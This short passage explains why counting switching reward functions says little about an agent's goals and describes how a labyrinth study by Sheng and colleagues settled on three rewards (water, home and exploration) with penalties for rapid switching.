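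If agents can switch reward functions at every step, counting the functions needed to explain their behavior reveals little about their goals, even when constant rewards are excluded. The count never exceeds the number of available actions, because each action can be explained by a function that rewards it, such as a reward for always turning left. Learning more about their goals requires assumptions about how often agents switch and how reliably they pursue each goal. In the labyrinth study, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for rapid switching.

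They chose three rewards, partly because their model's predictions of unseen behaviour improved as they added rewards but levelled off from the fourth. The other reason was that the task had two obvious goals, water and home, which left the third reward to cover exploration.
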